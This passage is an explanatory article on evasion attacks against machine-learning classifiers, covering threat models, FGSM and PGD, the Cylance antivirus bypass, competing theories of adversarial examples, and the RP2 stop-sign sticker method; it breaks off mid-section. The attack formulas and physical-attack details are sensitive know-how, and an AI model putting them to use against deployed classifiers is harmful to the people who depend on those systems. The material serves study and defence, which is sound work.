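# Evasion attacks on classifiers: the stop-sign stickers and use beyond a model's tested scope

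## What an evasion attack is

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to the input of a trained machine-learning model, intended to make it produce a wrong output. The attacker does not change the model. For example, a spammer might pad an advertisement with harmless words to get it past a filter. The best-known example is a 2018 experiment in which black and white stickers made a model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but the idea is older and started with email.

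### Classifiers and decision boundaries

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A traffic-sign classifier, for example, takes a small photograph, stored as a list of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. It computes a score for every class on its list (stop, yield, speed limit 45 and so on), and the class with the highest score is its answer. Unless the developers have added a way to decline, it will assign a traffic-sign class even to a photograph of a cow.

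To build such a model, developers collect photographs that people have labelled. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers on those photographs come close to the labels. Next, the developers test the model on labelled photographs that they held back from training, and the share it gets right is its accuracy. Once deployed, the model receives new photographs with no labels, and its parameters normally stay fixed. Security researchers often call everything after training "test time", so a "test sample" in their papers may well be an input the model receives after deployment rather than part of the developers' test set.

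Every possible photograph can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest scores are equal and the answer switches from one class to another. A photograph of a stop sign normally lies in the "stop" region. The attacker wants to move it across the boundary while any driver would still see a stop sign. This is possible only because the model's boundary differs from the one people would draw between stop signs and everything else.

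### Evasion, poisoning, backdoors and plain error

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The March 2025 edition sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's aims, powers and knowledge. Evasion attacks happen at the deployment stage and require control over the inputs that the finished model receives. The attacker's change to an input is called a perturbation, and an input that the model gets wrong because of that change is called an adversarial example.

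Poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker can poison the sign classifier by slipping mislabelled photographs into its training set, so that it learns a worse boundary. A backdoor attack combines control of the training data with control of the inputs in use. The attacker might add a small yellow square to some of the training photographs of stop signs and label them "speed limit", so that the model learns to connect the square with that answer. The model then works normally until the attacker puts a yellow square on a real stop sign. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require both kinds of control, though they add that an attacker can also plant one through the training code.

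A backdoor and an evasion attack may look the same from the roadside, since in both a sticker on a sign leads to a wrong answer. The remedies differ because a developer has some chance of finding a backdoor by inspecting the training data, but this doesn't help against evasion, where the training data can be clean.

Ordinary error involves no attacker. The NIST taxonomy expressly excludes inaccuracy and other failures that occur without adversarial use. The distinction matters because the two kinds of failure occur at different rates. Without an attacker, a classifier that fails on one photograph in ten thousand will fail about that often, but an attacker who finds out which photograph it is can present it every time.

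### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, a claim that somebody fooled a classifier carries little information.

A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, which makes it easier because the input can cross any part of the boundary. Usage of these terms varies. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that older work called an attack "targeted" when it was directed at a particular user or set of inputs, whatever the wrong answer. NIST is also slightly inconsistent. Its general description of evasion refers to a class the attacker chooses, while its more detailed treatment includes both kinds of attack.

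Evasion attacks are also classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study the case mainly to learn how much damage an attack could do at worst. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model but may be able to submit inputs and observe the answers. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. Biggio and Roli reasonably object that even a black-box attacker knows something. For example, anyone attacking a sign classifier knows that it takes pictures as input and that its developers trained it on pictures of signs.

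That much is often enough to build a copy. The attacker trains a similar model, called the surrogate, works out a white-box attack on it, and tries the resulting input on the target. If the target also misclassifies the input, the attack transfers.

Evasion attacks can be digital or physical, depending on what the attacker can change. A digital attacker edits the file or the pixel values directly. A physical attacker alters an object that a camera then captures, so the perturbation has to survive changes in distance, angle and light. NIST's examples include printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition. Object detectors are models that find objects in a whole scene, draw a box round each and name it. They are harder still to attack, since the perturbation must work across several candidate boxes of different sizes.

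### Snow, graffiti and a sign turned round

If falling snow covers half a stop sign and the classifier labels it "yield", that is an ordinary error because nobody caused it on purpose. The error is very likely due to distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained and tested on and those it receives in use. It would be an evasion attack if someone had packed the snow onto the sign to get that label.

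Random graffiti is a harder case. Somebody changed the sign on purpose, but was thinking of passers-by rather than a classifier. By the definition this is not evasion, even if the classifier fails. Yet an attacker could paint the same marks to cause that failure, and the camera would record the same pixels, so a photograph alone cannot show whether an evasion attack took place. The developer may make the same repair in both cases, but the estimate of how often and where the failure will occur would differ.

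A vandal who turns a stop sign to face the wrong way has not carried out an evasion attack, even if the aim was to confuse automated cars. The camera now records only the grey back of the sign, so a classifier that does not answer "stop" has made no mistake. A human driver would miss the sign too. If the vandal turned the sign only far enough that drivers could still read it but the classifier could not, that would be an evasion attack.

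Under this definition, the change does not have to be small or clever. Theoretical work often considers only small changes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, starts from examples so close to the original that a person sees two identical pictures. Attacks outside the laboratory tend to be cruder. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some by people in masks and some with deepfakes or pictures of other people. NIST counts these as evasion, although a good mask might also have fooled a human clerk, which does not fit well with the idea that people still recognise the original. NIST also reports a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake web pages built to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain,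 researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, for which the attackers had mostly just cropped, masked or blurred images.

### From spam filters to neural networks

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each word a weight according to how much more often it occurs in spam than in ordinary mail, adds up the weights and marks the message as spam if the total passes a threshold. The spammer's best move is therefore to add the lowest-weighted words available until the total drops below the threshold. On a collection containing 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the attack. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481.

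Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounted for this strategy, which brought the misses back down to 93. The result depends on the generous assumption that each side knows the other's costs and methods. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek soon called the attacker's perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker might learn about a filter from the outside.

Nine years after the spam game, two groups independently developed a more general method. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Such a detector computes a number g(x) for a file x, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate, so the decision boundary lies where g(x) = 0. A defender can defeat an attack that barely crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly, so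 the researchers pushed g(x) as low as they could within a fixed limit on changes. Removing parts of a PDF may break it, so they allowed only additions. Against a linear detector, which adds up weighted keyword counts much as the spam filter adds up words, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade detection. The attack worked nearly as well when they computed it on a surrogate detector trained on only 100 files, with labels obtained from the target detector.

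Neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple computing units, at first seemed much harder to evade because the search stalled in regions where g(x) was almost flat. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the file towards known legitimate files, the search could proceed and most of the networks' apparent resistance disappeared.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, extended the study of evasion to image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a chosen wrong answer. For every picture they tried on every network they studied, they found such a change that was hard to see. In one set of photographs that had been classified correctly, the changes caused every photograph to be labelled "ostrich". Random noise was far less effective. On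 handwritten digits, the classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but it was never right on digits altered by the much fainter computed changes.

The same experiments tested whether perturbed digits transferred between networks. Digits perturbed to fool one small network caused errors in a second, similar network in 20.3 per cent of cases, and in 6.6 per cent in the opposite direction. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either network, so the size of the perturbation alone did not explain the transfer, though an attacker relying on it would usually have failed.

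Many later papers date the field from this work on images, but Biggio and Roli call that a misconception and credit the spam research of 2004. NIST traces it back further, to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li. The image work was still surprising, because people expected spammers to cheat but few expected a highly accurate network to fail on a picture that looked unchanged.

### The Cylance bypass

Evasion has also worked against a commercial product. CylancePROTECT, an antivirus program, used a neural network to classify program files as malicious or benign. On 18 July 2019 Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, announced that it had found a bias in the model towards a particular video game. The researchers appended strings of text from the game to malicious files, which changed the model's score enough for the files to pass as benign without any rewriting of the malware. According to Skylight's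 account in the AI Incident Database, the method worked on all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384.

This was a digital attack, and because there were only two classes, there was no difference between a targeted and an untargeted attack. The researchers had taken the product's engine and model apart to find the bias, so the attack was not strictly black-box. NIST lists it among demonstrations by researchers that did not lead to attacks in the wild.

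BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, replied on 21 July that the bypass was real but not universal, getting past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The company said it had added tamper checks to the code that extracts features from a file, changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features easiest to manipulate. It also pointed to other layers of the product, such as memory defence and script control. BlackBerry asked SE Labs, an outside testing organisation, to test the latest version, and then published *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) in September.

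The two sides were partly talking about different things, because Skylight's figures were for the classifier and BlackBerry was defending the product around it. The vendor conceded a good deal about the classifier itself. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice from a US body that tracks software flaws, gives the reported success rate as about 85 per cent and Cylance's internal figure as 50, and adds that an attacker would need little effort either way. CERT Coordination Center staff thought the patch should stop the published strings, but that the features left in the model "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". They based that judgement on an analogy with image models, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes tampering harder. They advised customers to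 keep using other means of detection alongside the classifier.

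## How a small change to an input changes the answer

Suppose a simple sign classifier has two classes, "stop" and "speed limit". It takes 1,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. The output is "stop" if the total is above zero and "speed limit" if it is below zero. A classifier that uses a weighted sum like this is called linear. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that a photograph of a stop sign scores 0.5.

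An attacker who knows the weights subtracts 0.06 from every pixel with a positive weight and adds 0.06 to every pixel with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.06 = 0.0006, but all 1,000 changes together lower it by 0.6. The score falls from 0.5 to −0.1, and the answer becomes "speed limit".

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.06. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical shift (one standard deviation) is 0.0006 × √1,000, or about 0.02. Flipping the answer would take a shift about 26 times as large, which will not happen in practice. Random noise is therefore a poor test for attacks. A tester could add it to the photograph a million times, get "stop" every time, and still know almost nothing about what an attacker could do with changes of the same size.

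The gap between the attacker's effect and that of random changes widens with the number of inputs. If there are n inputs, the average size of a weight is m and each input moves by ε, the attacker shifts the score by εmn, while random changes typically shift it by about εm√n. The attacker's shift is therefore about √n times as large, which is about 32 times for 1,000 inputs and nearly 390 times for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs.

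The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a change that is sure to flip the answer of any linear classifier. The attacker doubles the size of the score, divides the result by the sum of the sizes of all the weights, and moves each input by that amount in the direction that pushes the score toward the opposite sign. In the example, each input moves by 2 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.1, which takes the score from 0.5 to −0.5. The textbook also requires that the change leave the true class the same.

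### One step or many

In a neural network, the effect of each pixel on the output depends on the photograph. For a particular photograph, an attacker or developer can calculate how the output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient is the list of these rates of change for all the pixels. Developers compute gradients during training to decide how to adjust the parameters. An attacker with white-box access runs nearly the same calculation, but holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels.

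Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the photograph and y its correct class. J is the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On the linear classifier above, this is exactly the attack already described. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead uses the loss for the target class and moves the pixels to lower it.

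The method is crude but works well. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a network that normally misclassified about 1 per cent of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. With ε at 0.25, the error rate rose to 89.4 per cent, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 per cent. People can still read the digits after this change because the originals are almost pure black and white. Photographs need a much smaller change. In one demonstration, an ε equal to the smallest step in pixel value that an ordinary image file can record changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google.

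The weakness of FGSM is that the gradient describes the network only close to the starting photograph. A pixel's slope may reverse after a short distance, and a single long step would then carry that pixel too far. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)) )

It works as follows.

1. Start from the original photograph, or from a random point close to it.
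2. Compute the gradient and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, bring it back to that limit. This is the projection, written Π. Pixels must also stay within the valid range of brightness.
4. Repeat, often 50 or 100 times.

PGD became the standard attack after Madry and colleagues used it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It can get stuck, as the early search by Biggio and colleagues did, so researchers usually run it from several starting points. RP2, the algorithm behind the stop-sign stickers, also follows gradients but confines the change to patches on the sign.

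### What a limit of 8/255 means

An image file normally stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Under a limit of 8/255, every value may change, but none by more than 8, which is about 3 per cent of the full range. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. The 0.06 in the linear example would be about 15/255.

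This is the most common limit for tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a standard network classified 94.78 per cent of the unaltered test pictures correctly, but none of them when attacked at this limit.

The limit on how much each pixel may change is a substitute for requiring that a person see no important difference. A computer can check it easily, but it only roughly matches what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel may exceed the limit, although nobody would notice. A sticker exceeds it because it changes a small area by a large amount. A test with a limit of 8/255 therefore does not show how well a classifier handles stickers.

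*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reviews attacks that use other limits. Some limit the total length of the perturbation, measured like a distance in ordinary space, and others concentrate the change in a few pixels. The paper also distinguishes attacks that look for the most damaging change within a fixed limit, as PGD does, from those that look for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013.

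### Attacks without the gradient

An attacker who cannot look inside the model may still be able to submit pictures and read the scores. The attacker can then estimate the slope for one colour value by changing it slightly and measuring how much the scores change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so testing each one up and down would take 6,144 queries. Practical methods need far fewer because they change many pixels at once, but they give a rougher estimate of which direction to change the picture in.

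If the model returns only its final answer, the attacker can start from a picture that the model already gets wrong and change it in small steps towards the original photograph, keeping only the steps that leave the answer wrong. The result is a picture close to the original but just across the boundary.

A transfer attack, computed with FGSM or PGD on a surrogate model, may need no queries to the target model. It can work only if the two models share a weakness, and it is not obvious why they should. An explanation of adversarial examples therefore has to account for transfer as well as for why such small changes work.

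### Near-linear behaviour

The linear example shows that many small changes can add up. But neural networks are not linear, and the example does not explain why training would leave them vulnerable to the same attack. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right. Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that there was still no consensus.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes can fool deep networks because the networks are too linear, whereas early guesses had blamed their extreme non-linearity. Developers prefer building blocks that behave linearly over wide ranges because they are easier to train. One common unit, the ReLU, passes on its input unchanged if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The success of FGSM supports the linearity argument, because its formula is derived by treating the network as linear. When the researchers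 steadily increased ε along the FGSM direction, the class scores changed almost linearly and the wrong answers held over a wide range of ε, so the errors lay in broad regions rather than isolated pockets.

This also suggests why attacks transfer. Models that learn the same task may end up with similar weights, so changing an input in the same direction would mislead them all. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed digits to fool a deep network, then gave them to a simple linear classifier and a radial basis function network, which is far less linear. When both the deep network and the linear classifier were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. When both the deep network and the radial basis function network were wrong, they agreed 54.3 per cent of the time. The radial basis function network also misclassified many perturbed digits, but its average confidence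 in those mistakes was only 1.2 per cent. However, such networks generalise poorly, and the researchers had trouble training deeper versions.

The chief objection to the linear explanation is that real networks are too non-linear. A network of ReLU units computes a function made of many linear pieces joined together. If the linear explanation were strictly true, a photograph and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that networks are more non-linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

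That is probably too strong, because counting the bends does not show how sharp they are, and a network with many slight bends can still be roughly linear. But if the network were effectively linear, 100 steps of PGD would do no better than one step of FGSM, and in practice they do better. Salvatore and colleagues make the same point.

The linear account also does not explain why training produces such harmful weights. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, offered a geometric alternative. Natural pictures hardly vary in some directions, so a boundary can tilt along those directions and pass very close to the pictures without much reducing the classifier's accuracy on ordinary tests.

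### Patterns that people do not see

Another view is that the classifier is using real evidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out that training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not a person could see it.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst change the limit allows. A feature that is useful but not robust helps classify ordinary pictures, but a small perturbation can cancel or reverse it.

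To show that such features exist, the researchers built a new training set. They took a CIFAR-10 picture, for example of a dog, picked a class at random, such as "cat", and altered the picture slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". To a person the picture still showed a dog, so almost the whole set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. It classified 63.3 per cent of them correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent for a network trained on the original pictures and 10 per cent for guessing.

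In a harder version, a fixed rule determined the new label from the old one, so that every picture of a dog was labelled a cat, for example. A network that learned from the visible contents would get nearly every test picture wrong. The trained network got 43.7 per cent right, so it must have learned mostly from the perturbations. They therefore contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the labelled class.

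If different networks learn the same hidden patterns, we would expect perturbations that fool one network to fool others too. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The better a design performed after this training, the more often perturbations made for the original network also fooled standard networks of that design.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge two objections. Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment could come from visible features that leaked into the perturbations. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network cannot learn to classify, so the hidden patterns cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the patterns are. If they were as good as ordinary features,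 a network should be able to learn good general-purpose descriptions of images from them alone.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how many attacks fit the theory that attacks exploit patterns in the data. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting points. If a perturbation also changed the outputs of these four, they took it to have altered a pattern in the data. If those outputs hardly changed, they attributed the attack to a flaw specific to the first network, which they call an adversarial bug. Against a standard CIFAR-10 network, a sizeable share of the successful attacks with very small perturbations were bugs. Above a certain perturbation size, most attacks used patterns in the data.

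The bugs were also fragile. In a test with perturbations of up to 16/255, Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the attacked pictures, as they had the training pictures. About 95 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label, but about 86 per cent of those made specifically not to transfer went back to the correct one. Ilyas and colleagues therefore seem to be right about most strong attacks, but their theory does not explain many of the weakest.

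Another of their experiments holds up less well. They had used a robust network to build a training set meant to exclude the brittle patterns, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new classifier got only 2.0 per cent of pictures right under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6 per cent for adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked pictures. Crawford and colleagues also found that the training set still contained brittle patterns, so the weakness may still lie in the data.

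### Ordinary error in high dimensions

A classifier's mistakes on slightly changed pictures may not need a special cause. According to Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, if a classifier gets a few noisy pictures wrong, we should expect it to also get some pictures wrong that are very close to the clean ones.

Suppose that somebody adds random noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 to every colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture, and that the classifier gets 1 per cent of the noisy versions wrong. If the decision boundary is flat, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

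d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹ is about −2.33, so d is 0.23. A typical noisy version is much further away, at 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. The nearest error is thus more than 20 times closer than the noisy pictures that revealed it. With only three inputs instead of 3,072, a typical noisy version would lie at 0.17, closer than the nearest error.

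Ford and colleagues then checked real networks, whose boundaries are not flat. For each test picture, they found the noise level that gave an error rate of 1 per cent, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most pictures in CIFAR-10 and in ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, fell close to the line the formula predicts. Individual pictures could be well off it; for one in CIFAR-10, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, but PGD found one at 0.159.

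Random noise as weak as the attack is a poor test, but this result shows that much stronger noise can be informative if the tester counts the errors. In the linear example, noise about eleven times as strong as the attack would flip the answer in roughly 1 per cent of tries (ignoring the limits on pixel values), and the tester could use that rate to work out how close the boundary is.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial case where they could prove more. The inputs were points in 500 dimensions, with one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million test points. A version of PGD that stayed on the sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner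 sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also proved that any classifier with error rate μ on the inner sphere has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. This holds however the classifier works and wherever its errors lie. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 per cent limits the average distance to at most about 0.10. Doubling that limit would require an error rate of roughly one in 600,000. The limit is so small because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Even if all the errors are grouped around one pole, a patch covering 1 per cent of the surface reaches almost to the equator, and so comes close to most other points.

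Photographs, however, are not points on a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the result as a warning, not as proof that robust classifiers for photographs are impossible. Photographs are unevenly spread and may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, and human sight does not follow a simple distance formula. The theorem also does not imply that a classifier must make errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose form suited the spheres on an unlimited supply of fresh points, and it reached a perfect solution with no adversarial examples. Because the theorem does not specify which errors a network will make, it does not explain why two networks share them.

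Salvatore and colleagues agree that high dimension is the cause, but look at the region that the network assigns to each class rather than at the space of all images. To sample this region for a standard CIFAR-10 network, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence in a class passed 90 per cent. The resulting pictures varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions. By the same measure, real photographs of one class varied in about 10. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog will be close to it.

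They tested this on 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the best. Random pictures were also further from those regions. This is a correlation, and the sampling method gives some reason for caution. If a slight change to a noise picture is enough for the network to confidently classify it as a cat, the sampled picture is still almost pure noise, and noise varies in every direction. The high dimension may then partly reflect how close the region is, rather than explain it.

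### Features that share neurons

A more recent account starts from how networks store information. A layer with 20 units has room for 20 features in completely separate directions. Networks often represent many more than that by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This usually does little harm because only a few features are active in any one picture. The cost is interference, as activating one feature also slightly activates the others that overlap with it. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the reading for feature j is

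aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. An attacker can nudge many unrelated features so that their small overlaps all push feature j the same way. This is the linear example again, with features in place of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units, so the features overlapped. They controlled the overlap by varying how rare the features were in the training data, and more overlap generally made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training also reduced the overlap. They couldn't set the overlap directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they estimated it from how well a second network could reconstruct a layer's activity. By that estimate, the more robust versions of ResNet18 had less overlap.

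Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied small networks whose overlaps they could read off exactly. They used the overlaps to calculate the best perturbation, and PGD found perturbations that pointed in nearly the same direction. When the network had enough units to keep all its classes separate, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change large enough to switch the answer also changed the true class.

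Their account also predicts that attacks will transfer between networks whose features overlap in the same way. Networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently when the inputs in the training data varied independently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98 per cent transferred. This is good evidence that shared overlaps can cause transfer, at least in networks this small.

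The evidence is weaker in realistic image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues squeezed the last stage of a CIFAR-10 classifier into two dimensions, so that its ten classes had to overlap heavily. The overlaps had a correlation of 0.89 with how an attack moved the scores of the classes it was not aimed at. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Both figures come only from successful attacks, so attacks still worked when overlap in the last stage explained little about them. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

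The account could still fit with the hidden patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe, since those patterns may be among the features that overlap. But Ilyas and colleagues hold that a pattern's brittleness depends on the data and on the changes the attacker may make, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that it depends on what the pattern overlaps with. On the second view, the same pattern could be robust in one network and brittle in another. The direct test would be to change only the overlap in a full-size classifier, but Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing this.

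## The stop-sign sticker experiment

FGSM and PGD set the value of every pixel directly. An attacker at the roadside can change only the sign and does not control the conditions under which a camera photographs it. In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether a perturbation could still fool a classifier under those conditions. Kurakin and colleagues had printed perturbed pictures on paper and found that a classifier could still misclassify them when they were viewed through a phone camera. Lu and colleagues had tried printed road signs and reported that the perturbations did not keep working as the camera's distance and angle changed.

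In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) built an attack that did work on a real stop sign. They put black and white stickers on the sign, and a classifier they had trained labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs from a lab test and in 84.8 per cent of the frames they sampled from video taken in a moving car. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), gives more detail on how the group made and tested the stickers.

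### What a physical attack must survive

A car's camera photographs a stop sign many times as the car approaches. The sign looks small at first and then larger, and it looks slanted when the car turns or changes lanes. Light and weather vary, and there may be dirt on the sign or the lens. A single fixed perturbation has to fool the classifier in most of these pictures, because a car would probably combine the classifier's outputs from several frames before acting.

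The attacker cannot control the background either. Digital attacks usually spread the perturbation over the whole picture, including the trees and sky behind the sign. On a road, that would mean putting up a printed background around the sign, which people would notice.

A physical perturbation also has to be strong enough for a camera to register it from a distance, so people will probably be able to see it too. Eykholt and colleagues therefore made theirs look like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

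Printers also add errors because they cannot reproduce every colour an attack may require. The software then resizes the photograph to the classifier's input size, which blends neighbouring pixels and can remove fine detail.

### Building up the RP2 objective

The group called its algorithm Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. Like PGD, it follows gradients. The difference lies in the objective, which is the quantity the algorithm tries to make as small as possible. For a single photograph x, the objective is

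λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y\*)

Here δ is the perturbation, f(x + δ) is the classifier's output for the perturbed photograph, and J is the loss for the target class y\*, in this case "Speed Limit 45". The size of the perturbation is ‖δ‖, and λ sets how heavily size counts. PGD keeps the change to each pixel within a fixed limit, whereas RP2 only penalizes size, so RP2 can make a large change if the loss falls by more than the penalty rises.

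This version would work on one digital photograph and probably fail on the road. The researchers made three additions.

The first is a mask, M, a grid with the same dimensions as the classifier's input. It has a 1 wherever the attacker may change the picture and a 0 everywhere else, so multiplying δ by M erases any change outside the permitted area. This keeps the perturbation off the background and lets the attacker choose its shape, such as letters or rectangles.

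The next addition is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot produce. The group took it from Sharif and colleagues' work on printed spectacle frames. It is called the non-printability score:

NPS = Σ꜀ Πₚ |c − p|

The sum runs over every colour c in the perturbation, and the product runs over every colour p that the printer can produce. Suppose a printer can produce only three greys, with brightness 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A sticker with a brightness of 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. A sticker with a brightness of 0.9 has no penalty, because one of the factors is zero. The penalty therefore pushes each colour towards the nearest printable one.

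The last addition replaces the single photograph with many. The complete objective is

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + averageᵢ J( f( xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ) ), y\* )

Each xᵢ is a different picture of the sign. The function Tᵢ fits the perturbation to that picture, so if the sign is rotated, the stickers rotate with it. The algorithm looks for one δ that keeps the average loss low over all the pictures.

Averaging discourages perturbations that work from only one viewpoint. Suppose there are two views, and J is the negative natural logarithm of the target's probability, a common choice. If a perturbation gives the target a probability of 0.99 in one view and 0.01 in the other, its average loss is about 2.3. If another gives 0.6 in both views, its average loss is about 0.5. Minimizing the average loss therefore favors the second perturbation, even though the first gives the target a higher probability in one view.

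Some of the pictures were real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. For the poster attack, Evtimov and colleagues used 34 of these, none from the classifier's training or test data. The algorithm also varied the pictures artificially by cropping them at random, changing their brightness and distorting them. In a similar attack from the same period, Athalye and colleagues used only artificial variations. Eykholt and colleagues argued that simulation alone can miss physical effects. This seems likely, but they did not run RP2 without the real photographs to measure the difference.

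### Where to put the stickers

One early sticker design spelled the words "LOVE" and "HATE", so that the sign read "Love Stop Hate". It worked in only ten of the 15 lab photographs. The researchers suspected that the letters covered parts of the sign that had little influence on the classifier, so they used RP2 to find the parts that mattered:

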